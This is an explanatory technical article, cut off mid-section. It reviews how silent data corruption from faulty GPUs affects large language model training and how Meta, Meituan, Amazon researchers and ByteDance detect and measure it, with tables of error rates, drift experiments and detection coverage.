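*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from Meta for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical problems and SDC caused 37 of 678 unexpected interruptions, or 5.5%. The earlier figure was 1.4%, but the new category is broader and includes NaNs as well as corruption that engineers found by evaluating the model, so the increase does not show that the hardware got worse.

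The engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven nodes. If each node had eight GPUs, the paper's overall rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 nodes per day implies that the table covers about 74 days. On that assumption, numerical problems stopped the job every two days on average, while a new faulty node turned up every ten or eleven days.

In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10⁷. All of them belonged to a single "expert", a part of a layer that processes only some of the tokens. The engineers identified the server responsible for those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. The damage was in the model's weights, as in a bit-flip attack, but either a faulty calculation or a memory error could have caused it.

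Automation handled most of the other failures, but these investigations took several hours to several days. Meta has since built a test much like Adept's, in which single nodes train on fixed data and engineers compare the resulting checkpoints. To make the results repeatable, they had to switch off some optimized attention code and a feature that automatically chooses the fastest algorithm.

### Disclosures from other developers

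Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, checks for SDC even when training metrics look normal. It trained its LongCat-Flash model on tens of thousands of accelerators and used idle moments in the run to make chips repeat a calculation. Any difference in the bits of the two results indicated possible SDC. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan chose the backward pass of attention, the part of a layer that relates tokens to each other, because it uses two kinds of arithmetic unit at once and proved the most sensitive to SDC. This check can find errors too small to affect the loss, which Google's method would probably miss. However, it covers only one operation and misses defects that produce the same error both times.

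Meituan made every operation in the run deterministic, which can slow training. The standard deterministic version of one operation was up to 50 times slower than the ordinary version. Meituan's engineers rewrote it to run at full speed, and their deterministic backward pass for attention reached 95% of the speed of the ordinary one. The system automatically handled all 20 faults in the run, but Meituan does not say how many were silent data corruption.

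Its engineers also found that different software versions of the same operations could change benchmark scores by more than five percentage points while changing the loss by 0.001 or less. No hardware fault was involved, and some of the variation may be chance, but these differences are a reason not to treat a normal loss curve as proof that small errors are harmless.

Other companies have disclosed less. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, describes SDC as a significant risk to model quality in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). DeepSeek's engineers want chip makers to add checksums or redundant calculations to the hardware and to give customers better diagnostic tools. NVIDIA calls the effect of SDC on large-scale training "poorly understood" in the abstract of a talk at the engineering conference @Scale.

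*How we keep GPUs reliable across Databricks AI* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes numerical corruption at Databricks, a data and AI company. The corruption can come from software or hardware, and its symptoms include NaNs, unstable training and drops in model quality that engineers discover only later. Before giving a node to a customer, Databricks tests it, including whether its GPUs jointly compute correct sums. The checks it lists for nodes already in use look for signs such as overheating, lost network connections and logged errors, but SDC can occur without any of these. If a GPU began miscalculating during a run, Databricks might well learn of it only from the damage to the model.

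## Fifteen faulty nodes compared with healthy ones at Amazon

Meta had no uncorrupted copy of the Llama 3 run to compare with, so it could not tell whether undetected errors had made the model slightly worse. Researchers from Harvard and Amazon's cloud division made that kind of comparison on a smaller scale in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). They obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of SDC, and trained identical models on these nodes and on healthy ones.

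The provider tests its nodes on installation and again whenever a customer returns one. The tests strain the arithmetic units and the links between accelerators, and include training a small language model whose correct output is known. Some of the 15 nodes passed at first and began to fail only after use in training, so nodes like these could corrupt a long run. The sample excludes defects that these tests cannot find.

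### Isolating one computation or one step

Ma and colleagues compiled the training program with XLA, a compiler that can fix the order of every operation. All the healthy nodes then produced identical bits, so any difference on a faulty node had to come from its hardware. Because the reference results came from other chips, the comparison would also reveal a defect that causes the same error every time.

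A difference alone does not reveal where the error arose. If the first layer's output is wrong, the second layer receives wrong inputs, and everything after it differs even if the chip makes no further mistakes. The team therefore ran each faulty node alongside a healthy one and overwrote some of its results:

- To isolate single computations, they compared the two nodes after every attention block and every feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), in both the forward and the backward pass. They then replaced the faulty node's result with the healthy one before the next block began.
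- To isolate one training step, they let errors spread through the whole step and compared the weight gradients at the end. After the optimizer update, they copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node, so that both began the next step from the same point.
- To measure the accumulated effect, they let both nodes train without any copying.

The healthy node did all the comparing, so the faulty chips could not corrupt the comparison. The method assumes that values arrive unchanged when sent from one node to the other. This is plausible, since all the nodes had passed communication tests and copying uses no arithmetic units, but Adept once found a value that had changed in transit between two machines.

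### Errors in single computations

In the first experiment, the team trained a model for 4,500 steps. The model had 16 layers like those of Llama 3 8B. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced wrong values. On Node 11, 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong. At the other extreme, the rate for attention in Node 5's backward pass was 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The smallest rates for individual layers are whole multiples of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which suggests that this is the rate for a single wrong value among the roughly 40 trillion that a layer produced during the run. If so, Node 5 computed one attention gradient incorrectly, along with several hundred values in the feed-forward blocks, and Node 15 made five errors in all.

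The errors tended to come in bursts. Nodes 7 and 14 computed correctly most of the time, with occasional spikes of wrong values. Errors on nodes 10 and 11 were worst in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts a heavier load on the system. On all nine nodes that made errors in the forward pass, attention outputs were wrong more often than feed-forward outputs. Meituan also reported that attention was especially sensitive to SDC, but in the backward pass.

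Ma and colleagues measured the size of the errors by dividing each one by the correct value and averaging over the wrong values in a block. The worst average was about 2% on Node 15 and 9.6 × 10¹² on Node 9. A relative error can be as large as Node 9's just because the correct value is close to zero. For example, if a gradient of 10⁻¹⁵ becomes 0.01, the relative error is 10¹³. In the next experiment, the total error in Node 9's gradients never exceeded 1.7%, so its wrong values were probably modest in absolute terms, unless the worst errors did not recur in that experiment.

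### Errors in one training step

The second experiment used a full 32-layer model. At each step, the team calculated

$$\frac{\lVert g' - g \rVert_2}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

where g is the healthy node's gradient for all the weights, g′ is the faulty node's, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The highest value at any step was 5.1%, on Node 11. Nodes 1 and 14 reached 3.7%, and the other 12 stayed below 2%.

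An error of 5.1% can turn the gradient's direction by at most three degrees. But the largest gradients contribute most to this measure, and Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. So an error that is small overall can still determine the updates of weights with tiny gradients.

All 15 nodes made errors this time, including the three that had made none before (Nodes 2, 3 and 12), although Node 3's error was at most about 10⁻¹⁵. Node 14 went from rare bursts of errors to wrong gradients at every step. Ma and colleagues suspect that their measurements suppressed faults in the first experiment, because the constant comparing and copying kept the accelerators less busy and a lighter load triggers fewer errors. The second experiment also had twice as many layers and a batch 16 times as large, so the measurements may not explain the whole difference.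 The error rates from the first experiment are therefore probably lower than those in ordinary training.

### Matching losses and drifting weights

The team then trained the 32-layer model for 2,500 steps without correcting anything. The loss curves on all the faulty nodes were practically identical to the healthy node's, but the weights moved steadily further from the healthy node's. Node 13's weights matched exactly until step 450 and then began to drift quickly.

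The weights on most of the nodes drifted at similar speeds, although the nodes' error rates in the first experiment differed by many orders of magnitude. If the errors themselves were driving the drift, Node 11's weights should have drifted far faster than those on a node that rarely produced errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only triggers the drift, and that the training process then amplifies the difference.

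The model with a single weight w and loss L = ½aw², in which each update multiplies w by 1 − ηa, illustrates how this can happen. If two copies of it differ slightly, each update multiplies the difference by the same factor. If the loss curves upward (a is positive) and the learning rate is small, the factor is between 0 and 1 and the difference shrinks. If the loss curves downward, as it does at the top of a ridge, the factor is greater than 1 and the difference grows. A model with billions of weights can have directions of both kinds at once. If a difference grows by a factor r at every step, the number of steps it needs to grow from ε to D is

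$$n = \frac{\ln(D/\varepsilon)}{\ln r}$$

If an error grows 5% per step, one that starts a million times smaller reaches the same size only about 280 steps later. So the size of the first error affects when the drift becomes noticeable, but has little effect on how fast it then grows.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of small image classifiers deterministically, slightly changing the weights of one in each pair. The distance between the two did not grow exponentially, although the formula assumes it does. It grew in almost the same way whatever the size of the change, as on Amazon's nodes. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to separate the two classifiers, but the same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through.

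Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one initial weight to the next number FP32 can represent, which is about as mild as a bit flip can be. The resulting image classifiers disagreed with each other on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% for classifiers that differed in every random choice, including all their initial weights. Their accuracy varied by about 0.2 percentage points. In a linear model, where the loss has only one minimum, the same change altered no predictions.

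Language models can behave in the same way, but the timing matters. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter model very slightly and continued training both versions on the same data. When they made the change at step 2,000, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token in about 27% of cases 1,000 steps later. When they made it at step 4,000, the figure was at most 1.5%. Varying the size of the change a hundredfold had little effect on how far the weights moved apart.

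Liu and colleagues also found a case in which 28 of 200 answers on a reasoning test changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. Each question had two options, so the model was close to guessing and its answers were easy to change. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, similar changes altered only about 2% of next-token predictions.

The small model's sensitivity closely followed the learning rate. In Amazon's experiment, the learning rate was still rising for the first 2,000 of the 2,500 steps (the warm-up, which most large runs use to avoid instability). The nodes might well have drifted more slowly later in a full run.

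Ma and colleagues' experiment does not establish their further inference that the models were heading for different local minima, or separate low points of the loss. It covered 2.5% of a 100,000-step schedule, so the models were probably far from any minimum. Kwok and colleagues used a more direct test, calculating the loss along a straight line between two sets of trained weights. If the loss rises in between, the two models are in different valleys.

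### Fine-tuning compared with a changed random seed

To find out whether the drift matters, Ma and colleagues took Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For each set, they fine-tuned one copy on a healthy node and one on each faulty node, all with the same random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. They fine-tuned another copy on a healthy node with a different seed. They then counted how often each copy's answers to the test questions differed from those of the first healthy-node copy.

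| Task | Training examples | Faulty nodes with changed answers | Share of answers changed on those nodes | Share changed by a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 9 of 15 | 2.7–4.1% | 5.3% |
| OpenbookQA | 11,920 | 10 of 15 | 14.1–17.4% | 18.7% |
| ScienceQA | 12,700 | 9 of 15 | 2.5–21.5% | 14.6% |
| CosmosQA | 25,260 | 11 of 15 | 3.3–6.2%, and 100% on Node 6 | 6.7% |
| MathQA | 29,837 | 11 of 15 | 32.3–42.2% | 56.8% |
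| RACE | 87,900 | 12 of 15 | 6.4–7.0%, and 100% on Node 6 | 10.0% |

Faults generally affected more nodes on tasks with larger training sets, presumably because longer runs give a fault more chances to appear. Nodes 2 and 12 matched the healthy node on all six tasks, although both had produced wrong gradients in pretraining.

On most tasks, a node's answers either did not change or changed by an amount typical of the task. On RACE, 7.0% of the answers changed on Node 11 and 6.6% on Node 15, although Node 15 had apparently made only five errors in the whole first experiment. This similarity is what one would expect if a single small error is enough to start the drift, but the two nodes' error rates may also have been closer during fine-tuning.

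According to Ma and colleagues, SDC changed no more answers than a new seed did. Leaving aside Node 6's two failures, this is true of five tasks, but on ScienceQA six nodes changed more answers than the new seed did. The comparison is also rough because it uses only one new seed per task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports fine-tuning an older and smaller model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds. The average disagreement between two seeds ranged from about 2% to 32% across tasks. On BoolQ it was 5.2%, almost the same as in Amazon's experiment.

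Changed answers were not necessarily worse. On ScienceQA, all nine affected nodes produced a more accurate model than the first healthy run did, and so did a second healthy run with a new seed. The first run's lower accuracy was probably due to chance.

Node 6's loss rose suddenly near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model had an accuracy of zero. Its RACE model also scored zero. Random guessing would have done better, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Nodes 4 and 7 also had loss spikes on CosmosQA, but in the middle of the run, and both models recovered to an accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.8% on the healthy node. Node 6 might have recovered too if its spike had come earlier.

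The earlier experiments gave no warning of this failure:

| Node | Share of wrong attention outputs, forward pass | Largest gradient error in one step | CosmosQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9 × 10⁻² | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.4% | 0% |
| 14 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.7% | 89.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 90.8% |

Node 11 produced wrong attention outputs about 17 million times as often as Node 6, yet its model was fine. Ma and colleagues did not identify the error that caused Node 6's spike. An operator watching the loss could have noticed the spike and returned to an earlier checkpoint, but the loss showed no sign of the drift on the other nodes.

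### When corruption makes the loss worse

In a follow-up study in IEEE Micro, three of the four researchers looked for conditions that make SDC more harmful. They pretrained models for 5,000 steps on 12 faulty nodes, which they gave new numbers, and counted a node as worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy node's.

At a learning rate of 0.0005, none of the faulty nodes did worse than the healthy one. At 0.005, five did worse, and training on one node diverged. But the higher rate gave a better model on the healthy node, with a loss of 2.61 instead of 2.67. Developers who choose the learning rate that works best on healthy hardware may therefore be making faults more dangerous.

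The length of Adam's running average of squared gradients, set by β₂, had a similar effect. With β₂ at 0.95, the average covers roughly the last 20 steps, and at 0.999 roughly the last 1,000. Raising β₂ to 0.999 at the lower learning rate made results worse on six nodes, by up to 3.1%.

At the high learning rate, much of the risk came during the warm-up. When the researchers started the faulty nodes from a healthy checkpoint saved after the warm-up, the worst final loss was only 0.05% above the healthy node's. But with a different learning rate and β₂, five nodes still did worse after starting from a healthy checkpoint, so a run can still be at risk after the warm-up.

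The drift makes these results hard to interpret because each setting had only one healthy run for comparison. If training is unstable, any tiny change can alter the rest of the run, and some runs will have loss spikes even on perfect hardware. Repeating the healthy run with several seeds would have shown how often that happens. Without those repeats, it is unclear how much of the damage was caused by the errors and how much by chance.

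The evidence on model size comes mainly from one node. Node 10 made no errors while training the default model, which represents each token by 2,304 numbers. With 4,096 numbers per token, training was similar to training on the healthy node. With 6,144, the gradients had huge spikes, the loss rose slowly, and the run produced a NaN. The researchers suggest that a wider model may load the chip more heavily or produce more extreme numbers, which an error can more easily turn into a NaN. On the other nodes, the wider models did about as well as on healthy hardware.

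When the researchers skipped the steps that produced a NaN, the run on Node 10 still diverged after 1,500 steps. They also tried capping each gradient. In the runs with the high learning rate, a cap based on each gradient's recent size prevented divergence and reduced the number of nodes that did worse than the healthy one from five to one, but it raised the healthy node's loss by 0.6%. A strict fixed cap reduced that number to zero but raised the healthy node's loss by 2.2%. No cap prevented the NaN on Node 10. The researchers consider regular deterministic tests a more practical defense.

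### From one node to a cluster

In all these experiments, a single faulty node did the entire computation. In a large run, the node would contribute to only one of many data-parallel replicas, and averaging would shrink its errors. With 1,000 replicas, Node 11's worst gradient error would fall from 5.1% to about 0.005%. Averaging should make large finite errors less dangerous, but it would not stop the drift, which can start from an error of almost any size.

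The pretraining runs were also short. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes, and suggest that the runs may have ended too early or the model been too small. They had the nodes only temporarily and could not examine the hardware, so they could not link the errors to particular circuits or temperatures. Their checksum tests on the matrix multiplications proved unreliable. *TrainSDC* points out that researchers who work with faulty nodes also cannot choose where or when an error occurs. Ma and colleagues could not, for example, repeat Node 6's error at an earlier step to find out whether the model would have recovered.

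## Twenty-three defective GPUs at ByteDance and how they were found

Unlike Ma and colleagues, ByteDance's engineers could keep and closely examine the GPUs that failed in their own clusters. In July 2026, at the computer systems conference OSDI, Zheng and colleagues presented a study of 23 of these GPUs and of SDCHunter, the system ByteDance uses to find them. ByteDance found ten through offline tests that ran real training work, and the other 13 because they disrupted training.

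### Faults that looked like software bugs

In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 were normal. It spiked in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 too, but at different steps than in runs 1 and 2. Because the steps varied, the engineers suspected the hardware. They took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

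Six of the ten runs spiked. At that rate, two consecutive runs would both be normal about one time in six, so engineers who restarted the job twice could easily have concluded that the problem was gone. Like Adept's moving NaNs, the moving spikes were only a clue unless the training was deterministic.

Other faults crashed the program. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software counts how many tokens go to each expert, reserves memory for them, and marks which token goes where. On one defective GPU, part of this bookkeeping went wrong, so the counts no longer matched the data and the program stopped with a shape-mismatch error. The error message pointed to a line of code that had no bug, because the corruption had happened several operations earlier. In a similar case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder that should have kept a token's ID within the vocabulary, and the program crashed when it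 tried to read past the end of a table.

These two faults corrupted integers that the program uses to locate its data. Training can often tolerate a slightly wrong activation, but a token count that is off by one can crash the job. Such a crash damages the model less than a wrong gradient does, but it is misleading. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug and considered the hardware only when they had run out of other explanations.

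### When the faults appeared

Only 25% of the confirmed faults showed up in tests before deployment. Another 25% appeared within the first two months of service, 10% within six months and 40% around one year. (These percentages fit the 40 defective GPUs that ByteDance had found by the time of the paper better than the 23 it studied closely.)

Zheng and colleagues attribute the late faults to wear. The GPU vendor's analysis suggested that repeated heavy computation puts electrical stress on the arithmetic circuits and gradually changes their resistance.

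The dates alone do not prove this, because they record when each fault was first detected. A GPU could be defective from the start and run for a year before a workload exposed the defect. A better detection method introduced late in the period would also produce a cluster of late discoveries. Testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines in one large group of Google servers, yet Mitra and colleagues mainly blame manufacturing defects that the tests missed.

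ByteDance also observed that a GPU's error rate typically rises after its first error, which is better evidence of wear, but the paper gives no figures for this. Some of Google's chips also changed in service. Of the defective chips that Google sent back to manufacturers for analysis, 29% failed tests they had previously passed. However, Google did not choose these chips at random, and the manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them.

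ByteDance's records cover only about the first year of service, so they cannot show whether faults become still more common in older GPUs.

### Which operations and inputs exposed the defects

Zheng and colleagues recorded the operation in which each of the 23 GPUs first produced an error. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Operation | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4 |
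| Expert layers | 4 |
| Attention | 3 |
| Linear layers | 2 |
| Normalization (rescaling activations) | 2 |
| Scatter (writing values to chosen positions) | 2 |
| Averaging | 2 |
| Several operations fused into one | 2 |
| Other in-house operations | 2 |

Normalization, scatter and averaging involve no matrix multiplication, so a test that only multiplies matrices might well miss the six GPUs that failed there.

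Whether a test finds a defect also depends on the number format. The team ran matrix multiplication in six formats on the four GPUs that had made errors in it. One failed only in FP32 and one only in FP64. The other two failed in FP32, FP64, TF32 (a shortened form of FP32) and 8-bit integers. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, so they would have passed a matrix multiplication test that used only BF16, the main training format.

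Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to establish this, and Lei and colleagues traced a fault in another GPU to its BF16 matrix unit.

In repeated FP32 multiplications on three defective GPUs, two made errors whatever the size of the inputs, while the third made them only for inputs in certain ranges. The third GPU's errors averaged less than 0.001, small enough that later calculations can easily hide them. In FP64, one GPU gave a wrong result every time and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong less than 1% of the time. ECC error counts and temperature readings did not indicate any of these problems.

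To compare the defects, the team deterministically replayed the work that had triggered each alarm and counted how often the result was wrong. The error rate ranged from 100% to 10⁻⁶%, or one replay in 100 million. At one replay per second, an error that rare would take about three years to appear on average, so the lowest rates probably come from replays of single operations, which take a tiny fraction of a second.

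### How many checkpoints a rare fault can ruin

If a GPU has a probability p of causing a visible change in the loss at each step, engineers will wait 1/p steps on average before they see one. Zheng and colleagues estimate what this delay costs, as a share of the computation in a full training run:

| Visible errors | Expected wait | Polluted checkpoints | Cost of retraining | Cost of debugging |
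|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 step | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1 step in 10 | 10 steps | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 steps | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 steps | 1 or more | 1.510% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 steps | 10 or more | 1.510% | 290% |

The last two rows imply that the system saves a checkpoint about every 1,000 steps, since a wait of 10,000 steps then covers ten checkpoints. But 10,000 steps is only the average. The probability of seeing nothing for n steps is

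$$(1-p)^n$$

With p at 1 in 10,000, this probability is 37% for 10,000 steps and 5% for 30,000. In one case out of 20, engineers would therefore have about 30 suspect checkpoints. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions 100 steps as a typical interval between checkpoints. At that interval, the average wait would cover 100 checkpoints, although each would contain less new work.

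If the first visible error was the GPU's first error, every earlier checkpoint is clean. But the GPU may already have made smaller errors that changed the weights without showing up in the loss. To test how visible such errors are in the loss, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or by 10%. The loss initially differed by less than 5% from that of an unmodified run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the loss alone which of their ten checkpoints is the last clean one.

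The retraining overheads in the first three rows fit a run of 100,000 steps in which each repeated step adds 0.001%, plus a fixed overhead equal to ten steps. On the same basis, going back 10,000 steps would add about 10%. The table gives 1.51%, which would fit if engineers never had to go back more than about 1,500 steps. Zheng and colleagues call their estimates optimistic and say the real overheads were much higher.

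Debugging takes more computation because engineers have to reproduce the error. Each attempt uses 0.029% of the computation needed to train the model, and an error that appears once in 10,000 attempts takes an average of 10,000 attempts to reproduce. Reproducing it therefore uses 290% of the training computation, or nearly three times as much as the original run.

### ByteDance's earlier method

The debugging estimate is based on the replay method in ByteRobust, an earlier ByteDance system described by Wan and colleagues. ByteRobust replays the training job on small groups of machines, then regroups the machines and replays the job again.

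Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, each group has four consecutive machines, and the failure appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. In the second round, the machines in each group are six apart, and the failure appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so ByteRobust removes it.

This is quick if the fault appears reliably. A fault that showed up in only six out of ten replays would appear in both rounds 36% of the time. The method also assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say was typical of their SDC incidents. In 19 large training jobs, only 1.23% of failures required this kind of replay, because simpler measures resolved the rest. In one SDC case, however, the engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the faulty GPUs.

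ByteRobust also reports 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months. Zheng and colleagues cite this total next to Google's and Meta's figures for SDC, where it is easy to misread as a count of SDC cases. Wan and colleagues use "implicit error" for any failure without a clear indication of its source. The total consists of 5,506 jobs that hung, 442 that slowed down and 148 that produced a NaN.

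Even the NaNs were not all SDC, since bad data and software bugs can also cause them. Wan and colleagues traced four NaN incidents in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs. Three came from the infrastructure, which includes system software as well as hardware, and one from the users' own code. However, defective arithmetic units in two machines caused one of the hangs. The number of SDC cases among the 6,096 is therefore unknown, but probably far smaller than the total.

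### How SDCHunter finds a defective GPU

SDCHunter compares bits instead of waiting for a visible failure to recur. This requires deterministic training, so that a replay runs the same operations as the original job. ByteDance uses deterministic training all the time. Its engineers fixed the order in which GPUs add numbers, turned off automatic selection of the fastest algorithm, and rewrote some operations. They also fixed the communication pattern between machines, because a failed network card could otherwise change the order in which gradients are added.

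After an alarm, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash, SDCHunter returns to the latest checkpoint. It splits the data-parallel replicas into two halves and gives both the same training data, so every replica has a partner that should produce identical results.

Each replica is spread over many machines. In pipeline parallelism, one set of GPUs holds the first few layers, another set holds the next few, and so on. Each set, called a stage, passes its results to the next. SDCHunter calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the data at each handover and compares it with the partner replica's. If a model has four stages and the hashes match after stages 1 and 2 but differ after stage 3, the error arose in stage 3 of one of the two replicas.

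When two replicas produce different hashes, SDCHunter runs the same work on a third replica, made up of spare healthy machines, to find out which is wrong. The replica whose hash differs from the other two is the suspect. This fails only if all the replicas produce the same error, which is unlikely when defects are rare and independent.

SDCHunter then removes the suspect group of machines, and training resumes on the others from the last verified checkpoint. ByteDance's replays took fewer than 100 steps, and the affected job was running again within an hour.

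The search for the individual GPU continues offline. SDCHunter repeats the problematic step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and this time it compares the results layer by layer. The first mismatch identifies the operation that went wrong and the GPU that ran it. Engineers then run hardware tests on that GPU. If it passes, they replay the work that triggered the alarm until the error recurs. According to Zheng and colleagues, this part also takes less than an hour.

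Replaying a smaller job can hide the effect of a faulty GPU, because training software divides the work differently on a different number of GPUs, which changes the rounding. When the team compared healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs, the losses differed by more than the change a faulty GPU caused. SDCHunter therefore keeps the model and its division into stages the same and changes only how it groups the replicas. Checking every operation from the start was also impractical, since it made training take almost eight times as long, compared with 4.3% longer for checks at the handovers alone. Heavy monitoring also reduced the error rate on two defective GPUs, presumably because it changed the timing of the work. Ma and colleagues had suspected the same effect in their own measurements.

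### What deterministic training costs

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Other measurements suggest that determinism can slow training much more.

In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention. In its ordinary backward pass, many parts of the GPU add their contributions to the same gradient as soon as they finish. The deterministic version adds the contributions in a fixed order, so some parts have to wait, which reduced the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports almost the same figure for FlashAttention-3 and up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4.

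These figures apply to one operation rather than to a whole training step. At 37.9% lower speed, the operation takes 1.61 times as long. If it normally takes up a tenth of a step's time, the step takes about 6% longer. That is still hundreds of times the increase Zheng and colleagues report, so ByteDance presumably used a faster deterministic version of attention, though the paper does not specify which one.

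Part of the slowdown is avoidable. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, reordered the work so that fewer parts of the GPU had to wait, which made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. They also found that determinism adds little overhead to most other operations in a language model.

### What the coverage figures measure

Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs. In a separate test, they deliberately changed values during training and measured how many of these injected faults each method found and how quickly.

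| Method | Confirmed defective GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the loss and gradient size | 25% | 16–17% | 109–127 steps |
| Meta's Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% | | |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | | |
| NVIDIA's diagnostic tool | 30% | | |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% | | |
| Checking the optimizer's running averages against calculated limits | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |
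| Comparing all data | 100% | 100% | 0 steps |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

Comparing all data is impractical because it made training more than ten times slower. SDCHunter's hashing added between 1.1% and 3.9% overhead in tests on 128 and 512 GPUs. This excludes the time SDCHunter spends replaying old steps, during which the whole cluster makes no progress on new ones.

The 100% is weak evidence of how many defective GPUs SDCHunter misses. The paper describes the 40 GPUs as ones that SDCHunter detected, so any GPU it missed would not be among the confirmed cases. This also puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because a GPU that another method found and SDCHunter missed would not count. Like Google's replays, SDCHunter starts only after something has visibly gone wrong, so it misses GPUs that corrupt the weights without disturbing the loss or crashing the program. ByteDance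 runs a separate system that checks for errors during normal training.

The 91% figure for injected faults is more informative because the team knew how many faults there were. But real defects depend on the operation and its inputs in ways that arbitrarily changing a value does not reproduce.

A short replay is also unlikely to catch the rarest faults. If a GPU makes an error in a share q of all steps, the probability of at least one error in 100 replayed steps is

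$$1-(1-q)^{100}$$

This is 63% if q is 1%, but 1% if q is 0.01%. Hashes reveal errors too small to affect the loss, so q may be much higher than the rate of visible errors. But a GPU that makes one mistake in 100 million operations and performs 10,000 of them per step would have a q of 0.01%. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how SDCHunter caught faults this rare in fewer than 100 steps.

### Why estimates of the vendor test disagree

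The 30% figure for NVIDIA's diagnostic tool is one of three very different results for that tool at ByteDance. Wan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it found 70% of SDC-defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues later ran NVIDIA's tests on eight machines that had all produced SDC, and the tests identified only two.

According to NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD)*, the tool checks the GPU's arithmetic, its data transfers and all the memory that programs can use. In *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) Plugin*, NVIDIA tells operators not to run it on GPUs that are doing ordinary work, and recommends it when simpler tests have already indicated a hardware problem. Screening thousands of apparently healthy GPUs for rare errors with it is harder.

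Chance alone is unlikely to explain the low result on the eight machines. If the test caught 70% of such machines, it would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues point to earlier screening, since ByteDance tests all its GPUs before training and these eight machines had passed.

For example, suppose a company buys 100 GPUs with defects that can cause SDC. Its first round of tests finds 60, and the other 40 go into service and later corrupt training jobs. When engineers repeat the test, it finds 12 of those 40. The test has then found 30% of the defective GPUs that went into service and 72% of the original 100. The three results could therefore all be correct for different groups of GPUs.

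It is unclear whether screening explains the whole difference. Wan and colleagues do not say how many GPUs their 70% covers or how they selected them. A quarter of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' study appeared in tests before deployment, so not every GPU in that sample had passed earlier tests.

Longer tests would help, but only slowly. Mitra and colleagues report that Google checked the results of defective accelerators during real training and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours (45 days). If a test provoked errors at the same rate and they were spread evenly over time, an eight-hour test would catch such a chip less than 1% of the time. The test would have to run for about four and a half months to have a 95% chance of catching it.

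## Continuous checking over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance

ByteDance's AEGIS system checks calculations during normal training, whereas SDCHunter runs only after a problem becomes visible. Lei and colleagues report AEGIS's results from 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), including jobs with around 10,000 GPUs.

Continuous checking is useful because a defective GPU can give the right answer nearly every time. The team trained the same small language model 50 times on one such GPU with identical settings, and the loss went wrong in only one run. At that rate, a single-run test would pass this GPU 98% of the time. Because repeating every calculation would take too much compute, AEGIS runs lightweight checks and repeats only the calculations that look suspicious.

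### The checksum test for matrix multiplication

One of these checks is the checksum test, also called algorithm-based fault tolerance, which dates from 1984. It uses the fact that the result of multiplying three matrices does not depend on where the brackets go. If **1** is a column of ones, then

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

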